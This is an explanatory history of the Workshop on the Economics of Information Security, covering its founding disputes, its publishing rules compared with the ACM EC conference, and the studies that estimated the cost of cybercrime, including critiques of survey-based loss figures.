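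At the 2003 RSA Conference, a large security industry event, three vendors said that the technology would help businesses secure their systems, according to OODA Loop (2003). Two days earlier, the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie had warned there that it would lead to "market dominance and lock-out". In May, WEIS invited John Manferdelli, the Microsoft executive in charge of the project, to give a keynote at Maryland, and Anderson spoke on competition policy. Schechter and two colleagues argued that the hardware would also help pirates by protecting file-sharing networks from the entertainment industry's attacks. The debate faded after Microsoft shipped a new version of Windows without the scheme, which Anderson says the company could not get to work.

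Some evidence supports Anderson's view that the dispute drew people to WEIS. Gordon and Loeb, who hosted the 2003 meeting, called Trusted Computing the hot topic of the time. Nomen Nescio announced the workshop to two cryptography mailing lists in a post solely about that topic, pointing out that at least two papers would deal with it. People were evidently recommending the meeting because of it.

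Even so, the doubling is easy to explain without the dispute. The organisers had kept the first workshop to about 35 people, so its size is a poor measure of how many wanted to come. The second had a year's reputation, a host near Washington, and a broader theme. Anderson opened the final call in February, *Economics and Information Security* (2003), by asking whether society spends too much or too little on hackers, the police and the army, a question that concerned many people after the attacks of September 2001. Attendance also kept rising after the dispute ended. The dispute probably drew some people in 2003, but attendance might have grown almost as fast if the organisers had simply lifted the limit.

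How the organisers handled the dispute may have mattered more than the publicity. Anderson was both a founder of the workshop and a party to the dispute, but a keynote from his main opponent kept the meeting from looking like a campaign and gave theorists a problem to work on. One economist, Dirk Bergemann, and three computer scientists wrote the 2004 paper.

### Three directions of growth

In 2012, Anderson thought the field had grown in three directions. One was breadth, as researchers combined security with one branch of economics after another, and with psychology and some of the humanities. A 2011 keynote was on neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain makes economic choices. In 2012 Vaibhav Garg, Chris Kanich and Camp compared countries and found that participation in online crime varied with command of English, the size of the labour market and local corruption, but not with income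 per head.

Researchers also kept working on the topics that had already produced useful results. Anderson's examples were the behavioural studies and the statistics of online crime, but work on the Gordon-Loeb model lasted similarly long. Gordon and Loeb discussed it at the first two workshops, and people were still extending it in 2023, when Austin Ebel added an attacker who decides whether an attack is worth the effort. The defender may then do best to spend just enough to deter the attacker altogether, which can be more than the original model recommends.

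The last direction was towards new applications, such as payment cards, electricity meters and online pornography. Speakers have kept adding more. In 2024 Chitra Marti examined whether market concentration among suppliers of hospital software affects data breaches, and found that hospitals rarely change their software even after a breach. In 2026 Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas asked whether criminals were gaining much from using AI to write programs, and found little change so far.

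Anderson based his scheme on impression rather than a count, and some papers fit more than one heading. He also did not discuss the drawbacks of breadth. The WEIS (2024) agenda included a case for an Icelandic force to carry out cyber operations with NATO, which is far from the question of who pays when a cash machine goes wrong. A workshop that accepts every topic related to security can neglect the question that economists and engineers needed each other to answer.

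### The meetings since Anderson's death

Anderson died in his sleep on 28 March 2024, aged 67, twelve days before the Dallas meeting opened. The organisers held a panel in his memory over lunch on the first day, and Camp, a member of the first committee, chaired the session before it. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, gave the plenary talk. Authors had submitted their papers by the end of November, so the meeting could follow plans made while Anderson was alive, which made it a poor test of whether the series could continue without him.

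One paper in Dallas complicated an old argument in the field. Attackers can flood a victim by sending small requests, forged to look as if they came from the victim, to badly configured machines that reply with much more data. A network operator who prevents this protects other people but gains almost nothing, so Varian had wanted to make operators pay for the damage. As Grossman reported in net.wars' *Core values* (2024), Richard Clayton, a long-time colleague of Anderson's, instead began posting a weekly list of the largest attacks in a private channel for operators. They could then look for the source in their own records.

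The attacks dropped noticeably. Clayton and Collier attribute this to the ties among senior network engineers, some of whom had known one another for decades and took pride in keeping the Internet working. net.wars gives no figure for the drop, and the attacks could have declined for other reasons. If Clayton and Collier are right, an externality can be dealt with without liability, at least where the people who can fix it know and respect each other.

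WEIS met in Tokyo from 23 to 25 June 2025, where a researcher from Japan's AI Safety Institute spoke about the risks of AI. A year later, the 25th workshop was back in Berkeley. Susan Athey asked in her keynote why firms and governments do so little about the risk of a catastrophic cyber failure when almost nobody disputes that risk. She proposed that governments shape the market with incentives, careful regulation and free public tools. These two meetings are better evidence than the one in Dallas that WEIS can continue without its founder.

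WEIS may have been unusually lucky in its founder. The University of Cambridge credits Anderson with a gift for opening up new areas of research by gathering the right people for a workshop that then became a series. He had done this before with Fast Software Encryption and Information Hiding. Schneier wrote that Anderson created WEIS and "I just helped". Other organisers can copy the short entry paper, the mixed committee and the change of host every year, but nobody has tested these practices without someone like him at the start.

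Nobody seems to have written a history of the series for its 25th meeting, and the organisers held no session on the subject. The fullest accounts of the early years are still Anderson's memoir, Camp's 2006 article, and an editorial by Gordon and Loeb, all written by members of the first committee.

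## Giving economists and computer scientists publishable credit

Economists and computer scientists who present a joint paper at WEIS still have to publish it somewhere, and their fields' publishing customs conflict. Archival proceedings count as final publication, so publishing there may rule out the journal article the economist needs. But if the coauthors wait for a journal, the computer scientist may have no publication from the work for years.

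### The weight of five journals

In an American economics department, a junior professor has several years to win tenure, a permanent post, and must leave if the department denies it. Five general journals have a large influence on that decision: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. *Publishing and Promotion in Economics* (Heckman and Moktan, 2020) traced the careers of tenure-track economists at the 35 top-ranked departments from 1996 onwards. CEHD, Heckman's research centre at the University of Chicago, summarised an early draft under the same title. In that draft, economists with three articles in these journals received tenure at a rate 370% higher than those who had published about as much but never there. A 2019 revision lowered the figure to 310%, or about four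 times the rate.

Heckman and Moktan also sorted the economists into four groups by how often other researchers cited them. The American Economic Association's *The tyranny of the top five* (2020) points out that someone in the least-cited group with two top-five papers had a better chance of tenure than someone in the most-cited group with none. Part of this gap may reflect quality that citations miss, since citations take years to accumulate and referees at these journals read closely. But economists choosing where to submit a paper have to go by what departments reward, whatever the departments' reasons. Most of the assistant and associate professors Heckman and Moktan surveyed at the top 50 departments called the number of top-five papers the most important influence on tenure.

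None of the five journals specialises in computer security, so a security paper has to interest economists in general. Heckman and Moktan also worried that untenured economists avoid large data-collection projects because these don't fit the journals' format easily. That would discourage them from much of security economics, where researchers often have to collect their own data on crime or breaches. However, the figures describe 35 elite departments. Business schools and other departments may accept a longer list of journals, in which case economists there would risk less by writing about security.

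### Economists' regard for other fields

Economists also read little outside their own field, which no publication rule can change. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) report that in 1997, 81% of the citations in the most-cited economics journals were to other work in economics, compared with 59% within political science, 53% within anthropology and 52% within sociology. They also found that from 2000 to 2009, 4.1% of the references in the *American Political Science Review* were to the top 25 economics journals, while only 0.8% of those in the *American Economic Review* were to the top 25 political science journals. These comparisons cover the social sciences, and economists may cite computer scientists more readily.

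They also used a 2006 survey that asked American professors whether interdisciplinary knowledge is generally better than knowledge from a single discipline. Among economists, 57.3% disagreed, against 25.3% of sociologists and 9.4% of psychologists. The survey went to 100 people in each field and 44% of the economists replied, so the 57.3% is about 25 people. That is too few to rely on the exact figure, but the gap between economists and the others is wide.

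Finance professors answered very differently, and only 9.6% of them disagreed. They use many of the same methods as economists but usually work in business schools. Although only 37% replied, anyone recruiting for a mixed workshop could reasonably start with business schools. Gordon and Loeb, who brought managerial accounting to the first WEIS, came from a business school.

Economists may also dismiss the evidence that security engineers bring. A professor Fourcade interviewed for an earlier book said that economists aren't allowed to argue by example, and that "when your causality is not identified, that's the end of you". By "identified" he meant that the data can separate the cause from other explanations for the result. Anderson's comparison of British and American banks would fail that test, since it had two countries and no fraud rates. His best-known paper, which the security referee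 had criticized for having no mathematics, was therefore also too anecdotal for many economists.

The difference affects reviewing too. Fourcade and her colleagues cite Michèle Lamont's 2009 study of panels that award interdisciplinary fellowships, which found that economists shared more uniform standards than members from other fields, felt surer of their judgment even of other people's subjects, and were more likely to stick together. A few economists on a workshop's programme committee might therefore get a paper rejected when the computer scientists disagree about it.

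### Penalties in funding

Interdisciplinary teams also have trouble raising money. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. They scored each proposal's "interdisciplinary distance" by how much of each field it contained and how far apart the fields were. By this measure, a proposal combining economics and computer science should count as more interdisciplinary than one combining two branches of economics.

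The greater the distance between the fields a proposal combined, the less likely it was to win funding. This held after adjusting for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution, and according to Nature Asia it did not depend on the year. The pattern doesn't show whether reviewers were unfair or the proposals were weaker. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, suspected the reviewers were the cause, because a specialist may be poorly equipped to judge how a team plans to combine two fields. If she is right, a committee with members from both fields, like WEIS's, should judge such work better than either field's own referees. Nobody seems to have tested this at WEIS.

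### WEIS's rules

The organisers of WEIS avoid the conflict over proceedings by not publishing any. They require that a submitted paper be new and that no refereed conference or journal accept or consider it during the workshop's own review. In 2026 authors submitted by 1 February and heard back on 6 March, so they had to wait about five weeks before sending the paper to a journal or another refereed conference. The organisers say they aim to give authors discussion and feedback before formal publication.

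Reviewing is double-anonymous, so authors and reviewers aren't told who the others are. This is awkward for economists, who often post drafts under their own names long before submitting them. The organisers therefore let authors keep presenting and discussing a paper during the review, provided they don't try to reveal themselves to committee members. Reviewers could still identify who wrote many of the papers by searching for the titles, so anonymity depends partly on their choosing not to.

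WEIS also sets no rules on length or layout. In its 2013 call for papers, WEIS explained that contributors came from fields ranging from economics to law, which have different customs on both. An economist can send a long draft meant for a journal, and a computer scientist can send a compact conference paper. This saves both of them work, but reviewers have to compare papers that differ greatly in length and in how fully they spell out their arguments.

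The invitation to submit a revised paper to the *Journal of Cybersecurity* afterwards is optional, so an economist can try a better-known journal instead. The *Journal of Cybersecurity* has one special collection for both the 2025 and 2026 meetings.

### Books, special issues and a journal

For its first dozen years, WEIS had no regular outlet, and a meeting's papers came out together only if somebody volunteered to edit them. The table is based on WEIS's *Past Workshops* and the later calls for papers.

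| Workshop | Outlet for selected papers |
|---|---|
| 2002 and 2003 | *The Economics of Information Security*, edited by Camp and Lewis (Springer, 2004) |
| 2004 | Issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*, edited by Anderson and Schneier (2005) |
| 2005 to 2007 | None |
| 2008 | *Managing Information Risk and the Economics of Security*, edited by Eric Johnson (Springer, 2008) |
| 2009 | *Economics of Information Security and Privacy*, edited by Moore, Pym and Ioannidis (Springer, 2010) |
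| 2010 | None |
| 2011 | *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III*, edited by Schneier (Springer, 2012) |
| 2012 | *Economics of Information Security and Privacy*, edited by Böhme (Springer, 2013) |
| 2013 | Organisers promised an edited volume |
| 2015 and 2016 | Invitations to a special issue of the *Journal of Cybersecurity* |
| 2025 and 2026 | Special collection of the *Journal of Cybersecurity* |

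Gaps in the series of volumes show how fragile this arrangement was. The 2011 volume is numbered III, though WEIS lists no volume II. The organisers of the 2013 meeting announced a book for policymakers, managers and academics, but in 2018 WEIS listed no volume for 2013 or any later year.

*IEEE Security & Privacy* is a magazine that shares its name with the Oakland symposium. It could bring the workshop's arguments to working engineers, but an article there does less for an academic career than a paper at the symposium. The Springer books had a similar limitation. Moore, Pym and Ioannidis (2010), in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy*, collected 15 chapters from the London meeting, including their own introduction, and the workshop's programme committee had reviewed them. One chapter, "The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games", modelled how computer users choose their protection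 badly when they don't know one another's incentives. The publisher aimed the book at managers and policymakers as well as researchers. An edited book keeps a paper permanently available, but a chapter is neither a selective conference paper nor a journal article, so it helps little with a hiring committee in either field.

David Pym and Tyler Moore, two of the editors of that book, became the first editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Cybersecurity*. Oxford University Press launched it as an open-access journal in autumn 2014, according to a publisher's notice (Paskins, 2015, *Journal of Cybersecurity*), and the first issue followed in September 2015 (Austrian Academy of Sciences catalogue, *Journal of cybersecurity*). The founders' premise was that computer science is necessary for security but not sufficient. Landau, who edited the journal's section on politics and policy, observed in *A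 New Journal Dedicated to Cybersecurity* (2015) that meetings such as WEIS already crossed the boundaries between fields while academic journals largely did not.

She wanted papers that specialists and outsiders could both read. Besides security economics, the journal takes work on anthropology, cryptography, law and international relations. WEIS began sending papers there almost at once. Its 2015 call offered selected papers a place in a special issue, and the organisers repeated the offer a year later in *The 15th Annual Workshop on the Economics of Information Security*.

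Meanwhile, editors elsewhere were publishing special issues on the subject. IEEE (2015) ran one on observational and empirical studies of the economics of cybersecurity, with a companion issue. *Special issue on the economics of security and privacy* (Böhme, Clayton and colleagues, 2018) introduced one in *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology*, a computing journal. *Special Section* (Kauffman and Weber, 2020) introduced one on sharing and information security in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*, which business-school researchers read. Special issues give authors a refereed article in a journal that their own field already knows. But they depend on guest editors with time to spare, and an author who misses the deadline may wait years for the next issue.

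### Where four papers ended up

Papers have taken very different routes to publication. Eric Rescorla argued at WEIS in 2004 that publishing software flaws helps attackers, and his paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* the next year. The magazine was a good place for it because the people who had to decide whether to publish flaws were likely to see it there. Rescorla was a consultant, so he didn't need publications for tenure.

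Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Alessandro Acquisti presented an experiment on online shopping in 2007. They found that shoppers who could easily see how well each site protected their privacy would sometimes pay more to buy from a more protective one. The paper came out in 2011 in *Information Systems Research*, a leading journal in its field. A business school would value that article highly, but a computer science doctoral student who depended on it might have been looking for a job well before it appeared.

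Miller and Tucker presented their study of hospitals and encryption at WEIS in 2010 as "Encryption and Data Loss". Only a year later, they published it as "Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data" in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, a public-policy journal in which many economists publish. If WEIS had put the 2010 version in archival proceedings, they might have had to persuade the journal that the article was new. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme analysed laws that make firms report security breaches to the authorities. They presented the paper in 2015 and published it in 2016 in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, which the field had created as an outlet for its own work.

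None of the four reached a top-five journal. All of them are successes, so they are weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary WEIS paper. A proper check would follow every submission. Spiegel and Toivanen (2022) collected such data for EARIE, a yearly conference on industrial economics. For 2,261 submissions, they recorded how the committee rated the paper, whether it was accepted and presented, where and when it was eventually published, and how many citations it received. Anyone could trace the accepted WEIS papers, which are online, but tracing the rejected ones would require the chairs' records.

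### Letting authors choose

The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) has tried to satisfy both fields. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has sponsored it since 1999, and much of the research there concerns auctions, markets and game theory. EC publishes archival proceedings, but ACM EC's *Call for Contributions* (2026) lets authors ask for only a one-page abstract of an accepted paper to appear, with a link to the full text that must work for at least two years. The organisers say they offer this option because some journals would not consider results already in proceedings.

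All papers go through the same review, and authors choose between publishing a full paper and a one-page abstract only after acceptance, so the choice cannot affect the decision. If they choose the abstract, the economist can still submit the paper to a journal. The computer scientist still has an acceptance from a selective conference and an entry in its proceedings, although some departments may value a one-page entry less than a full paper. In exchange, the authors cannot submit the work to any other archival conference. They may also save a little money, since ACM charges some authors for publishing a full paper but nothing for an abstract.

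EC's organisers also offer to forward the referees' reports to a journal. The 2026 list includes all of the top five economics journals except the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and the *American Economic Review* joined that year. The journal may still reject the paper or consult other referees, but its editors have agreed to read reports from a computing conference. This responds more directly than anything WEIS offers to the problem that Heckman and Moktan measured.

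Unlike WEIS, EC also lets authors submit a paper that a journal is already considering, as long as the journal has not accepted it or asked for revisions. Economics journals can take many months to reply, so an economist who sent a paper to one in the autumn could submit it to EC in February but would have to miss WEIS. The WEIS rule reserves the meeting for work that authors can still change, but a paper awaiting its first journal report can usually be changed too.

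EC does, however, require every paper to use the same template and stay within 18 pages. This is a small burden when most authors write theorems or analyse data in similar ways, but it would be a bigger one at WEIS, where a lawyer's paper may share a session with a computer scientist's.

| Arrangement | Economists | Computer scientists | Readers and organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archival proceedings for every paper | Lose, because some journals then refuse the article | Gain a refereed publication within months | Readers get one permanent collection |
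| No proceedings (WEIS) | Gain, because every journal stays open to them | Lose, because an acceptance leaves no publication to count | Readers get free drafts with no publisher's record, and organisers save work |
| Authors choose a full paper or a one-page abstract (EC) | Gain, and can forward their referees' reports | Gain, though co-authors must agree on one format | Readers depend on the author's link for some papers, and organisers need a publisher |
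| Book or special issue of selected papers | Gain little unless their department knows the journal | Gain something, often late | Readers find the work more easily, but only in years when someone edits it |
| The field's own journal | Gain little at the top departments, more elsewhere | Gain a refereed article, usually later than a conference paper | Readers get a lasting home for the field, and editors need a steady supply of papers |

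### What the no-proceedings rule costs

WEIS's choice hurts computer scientists most. A committee reviews their papers much as at other conferences, but accepted papers get no volume, page numbers or publisher's record. A young researcher with a strong result therefore has good reason to send it to a security conference instead. If that conference accepts it, she can no longer present it at WEIS, which takes only unpublished work. The rule that protects economists may therefore keep some of the best technical papers out of WEIS.

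WEIS papers are also harder for readers to find. They are free on the workshop's website, but someone who searches a publisher's database for security research may not find them. A later bibliography lists the 2023 study of hacked towns with only the workshop's name, so readers have to know where to look. When a paper reaches a journal, it may have a new title, as Miller and Tucker's did, and its citations are then split between the two versions.

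Anderson and Moore published their survey of the field in several versions for different audiences. Anderson lists one in *Science* in late 2006, one for economists in January 2007, one for security engineers that August, a book chapter, and a 2009 article in a journal of the Royal Society. The separate versions probably reached readers whom a single version would have missed. Anderson was a senior professor and could do this without hurting his career, but a junior professor would spend months rewriting a paper that a hiring committee might count once.

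Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. *AI-Driven Research in Econ-CS*, a 2026 workshop on using AI systems to do research in economics and computation, also has no archival proceedings. Its organisers expect authors to post their papers online. The organisers then link to all the papers from a public index and let authors submit the same work elsewhere at the same time. WEIS already has its papers online and could relax its rule on simultaneous submission without spending anything.

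A volume of one-page abstracts like EC's would help computer scientists more, and economists would lose nothing. But someone would have to arrange it with a publisher every year, and WEIS changes its organisers almost every year. The gaps in the list of books suggest that the task would lapse unless a permanent body took it on, as ACM has for EC.

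## Measuring what cybercrime costs

Eric Rescorla and Rahul Telang opened the 2004 workshop in Minneapolis with a dispute over publishing software flaws. Their dispute helped push the field from models towards data. Rescorla opposed publication. He accepted that it makes vendors work harder, but worried that it also tells attackers how to break into the machines of customers who install patches late. Telang thought attacks would increase even without publication, as knowledge of the flaws spread.

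Anderson saw that who was right depended on the number of bugs. If a defender fixes 10,000 bugs in his earlier example of a program with a million, 99% remain, so an attacker can find another almost as easily as before, and Rescorla is right. In a program with 20,000 bugs, the same repairs would remove half, and Telang would have the better case.

Andy Ozment's finding that software improves with age supported the case for publishing flaws. Telang and others gathered further evidence for responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. But Ozment's data answered only part of Rescorla's objection, because they suggested that repairs use up the supply of bugs but could not show that this outweighs the harm to customers who patch late. Bug reports can also decline because people lose interest in searching an old program.

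As criminals moved online, researchers needed to know what they were doing, but the existing statistics were poor. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) counted over 100 sources of data, many from security vendors or police agencies with their own agendas. Some figures were also wrong by mistake. When Dutch police shut down Bredolab, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely), the reported total was 30 million infected machines, but the true number was probably about 3 million. Such counts often use Internet addresses, and one computer can have many addresses over time.

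### Detica's £27 billion

In a February 2011 report, Detica, a subsidiary of the arms company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of GDP. It estimated that citizens bore £3 billion of this, the government £3 billion and companies £21 billion. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the Cabinet Office had commissioned the report. In his memoir, Anderson called it a marketing brochure that Detica had persuaded the Cabinet Office to put its name on.

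Most of the company losses came from three items: £9.6 billion for stolen intellectual property, £7.6 billion for other industrial espionage and £2.2 billion for extortion. Anderson and colleagues saw no obvious foundation for the first two. They knew of no case in which early exposure had spoilt a drug company's patent, and they doubted that the public lost anything if a leaked bid led a rival to offer the government a lower price. On extortion, Detica had remarked that most cases go unreported. Anderson had heard the same claim a quarter of a century earlier from salesmen visiting a bank where he worked. They dismissed the bank's truthful denial of any extortion by saying that it wasn't allowed to admit it.

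Detica's critics raised these objections but did not replace the disputed numbers with better ones. They left espionage and extortion out of their own study because they lacked reliable evidence. The three items make up £19.4 billion of Detica's £27 billion, so the two studies mostly measure different things, and the true cost of espionage remained unknown.

The critics had started work because Sir Mark Welland, the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, asked them for figures they could defend. He wanted to know what was established, what they could reasonably estimate and what they could only guess. Anderson, Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore recruited five others, including Stefan Savage, who had tracked the marketing of fake Viagra; Michel van Eeten, who had studied infected computers; and the criminologist Michael Levi. Levi later described the result as a relatively "quick and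 dirty" calculation and wrote that no study of the subject could be definitive.

### Four kinds of cost

The group presented its study at WEIS in 2012. The study separated four quantities, which are easiest to see in a phishing attack. In such an attack, a criminal sends emails that imitate a bank's and collects the passwords of customers who reply.

- Criminal revenue is the criminal's gross takings, here the money withdrawn from the accounts.
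- Direct losses are what victims suffer, including the stolen money and the time spent getting their accounts back.
- Indirect losses fall on society whether or not a particular attack succeeds. If people avoid online banking out of fear, for example, banks have to keep more branches open.
- Defence costs include spam filters, antivirus software, police work and the inconvenience of missing a real message that a filter has blocked.

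The cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. Criminal revenue is not added because the victims' direct losses already include the stolen money. Detica had grouped direct and indirect losses together, although direct losses can in principle be measured accurately. The group also counted botnets separately, because one botnet can serve many crimes and adding its cost to each would count it several times.

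They generally disregarded victims' distress, which is hard to measure. This could be a large omission, since Home Office figures from 2005 put the average value stolen in a robbery at £109 and the cost of the victim's distress at £3,048.

When they had a figure for only Britain or only the world, they usually estimated the other by assuming that Britain has 5% of the world economy. These are some of their estimates of yearly costs, mostly for around 2010.

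| Item | Britain | World | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake antivirus software | $5m | $97m | Internal databases of three gangs |
| Unlicensed medicines | $14m | $288m | Leaked sales records and order numbers |
| Advance-fee fraud | $50m | $1,000m | A guess |
| Online card fraud | $210m | $4,200m | British payment industry figures |
| Antivirus software | $170m | $3,400m | Household survey and an assumed price |
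| Cleaning users' infected computers | $500m | $10,000m | American consumer survey, scaled down |
| Companies' general defences | $500m | $10,000m | A rough judgement |
| Law enforcement | $15m | $400m | Police and agency budgets |
| Tax fraud | $12,000m | $125,000m | British tax authority's estimate |

Anderson and colleagues estimated that tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. These frauds counted as cybercrime mainly because people now file their claims online. Card fraud and similar offences, which computers had transformed, cost much less. The researchers put them at a few pounds or dollars a head in the paper's abstract and a few tens in its conclusion, while their detailed estimates work out at about $10. New crimes such as fake antivirus software earned criminals a couple of dollars per citizen, but the indirect and defence costs of these crimes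 were at least ten times that.

They published no totals, fearing that people would quote them without the caveats, but adding up their British estimates gives the same ratio. Criminals earned about $114 million from the new crimes, or less than $2 a head, while dealing with botnets and infected machines cost about $1,240 million, or $20 a head. However, $1 billion of that was for cleaning computers and for companies' general defences, and without it the ratio falls to about two. Botnets also help criminals steal card details, and counting online card fraud as part of the takings would reduce the original ratio to about four. The ratio could also be higher, because nearly half the takings come from a guess for advance-fee fraud that the authors suspected was too high. The figures support the claim that these crimes cost society more than criminals earn from them, but not any particular multiple.

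Burglary and car theft, by contrast, usually cost victims more than society spends on justice and protection. A Canadian study estimated that victims lost $47 billion to crime in 2003, while the justice system cost $13 billion and protection cost $10 billion.

### The spam calculation

The best-known example is Rustock, a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010, much of it advertising knock-off medicines. Anderson wrote that it earned its operators about $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. Rustock's third of that cost comes to about $333 million, or about $95 for every dollar its operators earned, which Anderson rounded to a hundred.

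The $3.5 million may be a mistake. The 2012 study put Rustock's earnings at $2.7 million, which raises the ratio to about $123. Both that study and InternetNews' *Spam Not So Profitable?* gave $3.5 million a year for another botnet, Storm. Leaked payment records suggest an even lower figure for Rustock. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Hunting Rustock Controllers* (2011), accounts linked to the suspected operator earned nearly $2.14 million in commissions from one pharmacy programme over three and a half years, and about $200,000 from another in 2010. He may have had partners or other accounts, so nobody outside the gang knows the true figure.

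The calculation also attributes a third of the world's spam-filtering costs to Rustock. But the filters stop other threats too, and a company with a filter pays about the same even if a third of the spam disappears. The $95 is therefore an average, and society would probably have saved far less without Rustock. The calculation also omits some costs, such as the time people spent deleting spam that got through, which makes the ratio too small. It leaves out the sellers' earnings as well, although advertisers typically received only 35% to 40% of a sale. Some customers also got what they wanted. When researchers placed hundreds of test orders with such pharmacies, nearly all the products arrived.

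Anderson and colleagues concluded from the comparison of costs that society should "perhaps" spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and "certainly" spend much more on catching criminals. There is some evidence that disrupting the operators works. A team led by Microsoft shut down the Rustock botnet in March 2011, and CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* (2012) cites a security vendor's count that daily spam fell from about 150 billion messages to 94 billion a year later. Spammers had apparently not filled the gap, although a new botnet of a million machines would cost only $50,000 at the study's average price of $50 per thousand infected machines.

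But 94 billion spam messages a day were still arriving, so people still needed filters. Criminals may also earn so little from the new crimes because the defences work, and the study didn't estimate how much they would steal without them. By the study's rule, more defence is worthwhile as long as each extra pound spent prevents at least a pound of losses, and average costs can't show whether it does. The figures support spending more on policing, which received very little, better than they support cutting antivirus budgets.

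### How one answer can add $10 billion

Many estimates of what cybercrime costs came from surveys. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued that such surveys were useless for measuring losses. They presented the paper at WEIS a year before the cost study. If a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and scales the answers up to a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate.

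In surveys of cybercrime losses, understatements don't cancel out exaggerations, because someone who lost $200 can understate the loss by at most $200 but can exaggerate it without limit. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, with nearly 5,000 respondents, two answers would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total, but the Commission threw them out. Its estimates were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, which looks more like noise than a real fall and rise in losses.

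Honest answers can mislead too, because a few victims suffer most of the losses. Florêncio and Herley used the Pareto distribution, a standard model for wealth, in which the top fraction *P* of people hold a share *W* of the total:

*W* = *P*^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer a power law's exponent α is to 2, the more unequal the distribution. American wealth fits α = 2.32, so the top 1% hold 0.01^0.242, or about 33%. A survey of 1,000 households would therefore estimate a third of the country's wealth from about ten of them. In complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the average loss was $5,580 but the median was only $575. In a power law with that ratio of average to median, the top 1% of complaints account for 78% of the losses.

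Because few people are victims, a survey's useful sample is much smaller than it looks. One survey of 4,000 people contained about three phishing victims. If 1% of the population are victims and another 1% habitually invent answers, up to half of the reported cases will be fictitious, and surveying more people won't fix this. Victims may also be more willing to respond. If they are five times as likely to answer as everyone else, the estimated share of victims will be about five times too high.

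The US Federal Reserve handles the same problem in its wealth survey by sampling extra rich households, but nobody has a comparable list of the worst-hit cybercrime victims to sample from. Florêncio and Herley calculated that measuring phishing as accurately as an existing government survey measured card fraud would take over a million respondents. They advised readers to ignore any survey that does not disclose its methods or report the median as well as the average. Their colleague Adam Shostack proposed a small exception, distinguishing surveys of what people know from surveys of what they think. In his blog post *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack, 2011), he suggested asking anyone with a new survey for the section explaining how they had overcome these problems.

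Anderson and colleagues cited the paper but still had to use surveys. Their figure of $320 million a year for phishing multiplies 560,000 victims by a survey's average loss of $572, which they called "extremely suspect". Their $500 million figure for cleaning computers, one of the two entries behind the tenfold ratio, also started from a survey whose reliability they thought highly questionable.

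### The 2019 follow-up

The group had promised to update its estimates every few years, and did so once, at WEIS in 2019, with *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019). By then phones had replaced PCs as most people's main device, but the group reported much the same pattern. Tax and welfare fraud still cost a typical citizen hundreds of dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and new computer crimes tens of cents. Defending against the botnets and other infrastructure behind payment fraud and the new computer crimes cost tens of dollars. The group again advised spending more on pursuing criminals.

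The individual crimes had changed more. Payment fraud had more than doubled, but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Copyright infringement and sales of unlicensed medicines were down (Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, 2019). Slides for a talk that July, *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), give some of the numbers. Fraud using companies' telephone switchboards fell from $4.96 billion to $3.88 billion as calls became cheaper. Losses reported to the FBI from business email compromise, in which criminals trick a firm into paying the wrong account, rose from $226 million in 2014 to $1,298 million in 2018, partly because the number of complaints rose more than eightfold.

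The 2012 study did not include ransomware. Clayton reported that ransomware had earned criminals only $16 million from 2015 to 2017, though he thought victims' losses were several orders of magnitude higher. By 2021 ransomware was pushing up the price of cyber-insurance, so a ranking of crimes by cost can go out of date quickly. Clayton also advised caution about damage reports. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first estimated its losses from a malware outbreak at $255 million and later lowered the estimate to $84 million.

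"Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime" claimed in 2019 that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, now took place online. This had been a guess in 2012, but victim surveys in several countries had since supported it. A British survey found 3.5 million frauds a year, about as many as thefts. Surveys are more reliable for counting crimes than for adding up losses, because a false report adds only one case to the count. The claim about value is therefore more exposed to the errors that Florêncio and Herley described. The losses in Clayton's own examples ranged from about €10 a person per year in a six-country European project to hundreds of dollars in Australia, and he warned that the surveys had little consistency in their questions or methods.

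Riek, Böhme and colleagues tried to improve on earlier surveys by designing one specifically to measure what cybercrime costs consumers. They ran it in six European countries, covering seven kinds of crime and separating losses from spending on protection. Another estimate, published by NIST, the US standards agency, uses survey data from 2005. Its author thinks it is probably too low, since the digital economy more than doubled between 2005 and 2016.

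Schneier told Dark Reading that the 2019 study offered the best data not driven by a corporate agenda. He was not an outside judge, having helped Anderson to start WEIS, but the study's freedom from commercial interest was a real advantage over Detica. Outsiders still could not check much of the underlying data. The 2012 estimate for one email scam rests on unpublished support records from a single webmail company. Clayton, who had obtained many of his datasets under non-disclosure agreements, told his audience in 2019 that "this does not really look like science", because researchers could not share their data and so nobody could reproduce the field's papers.

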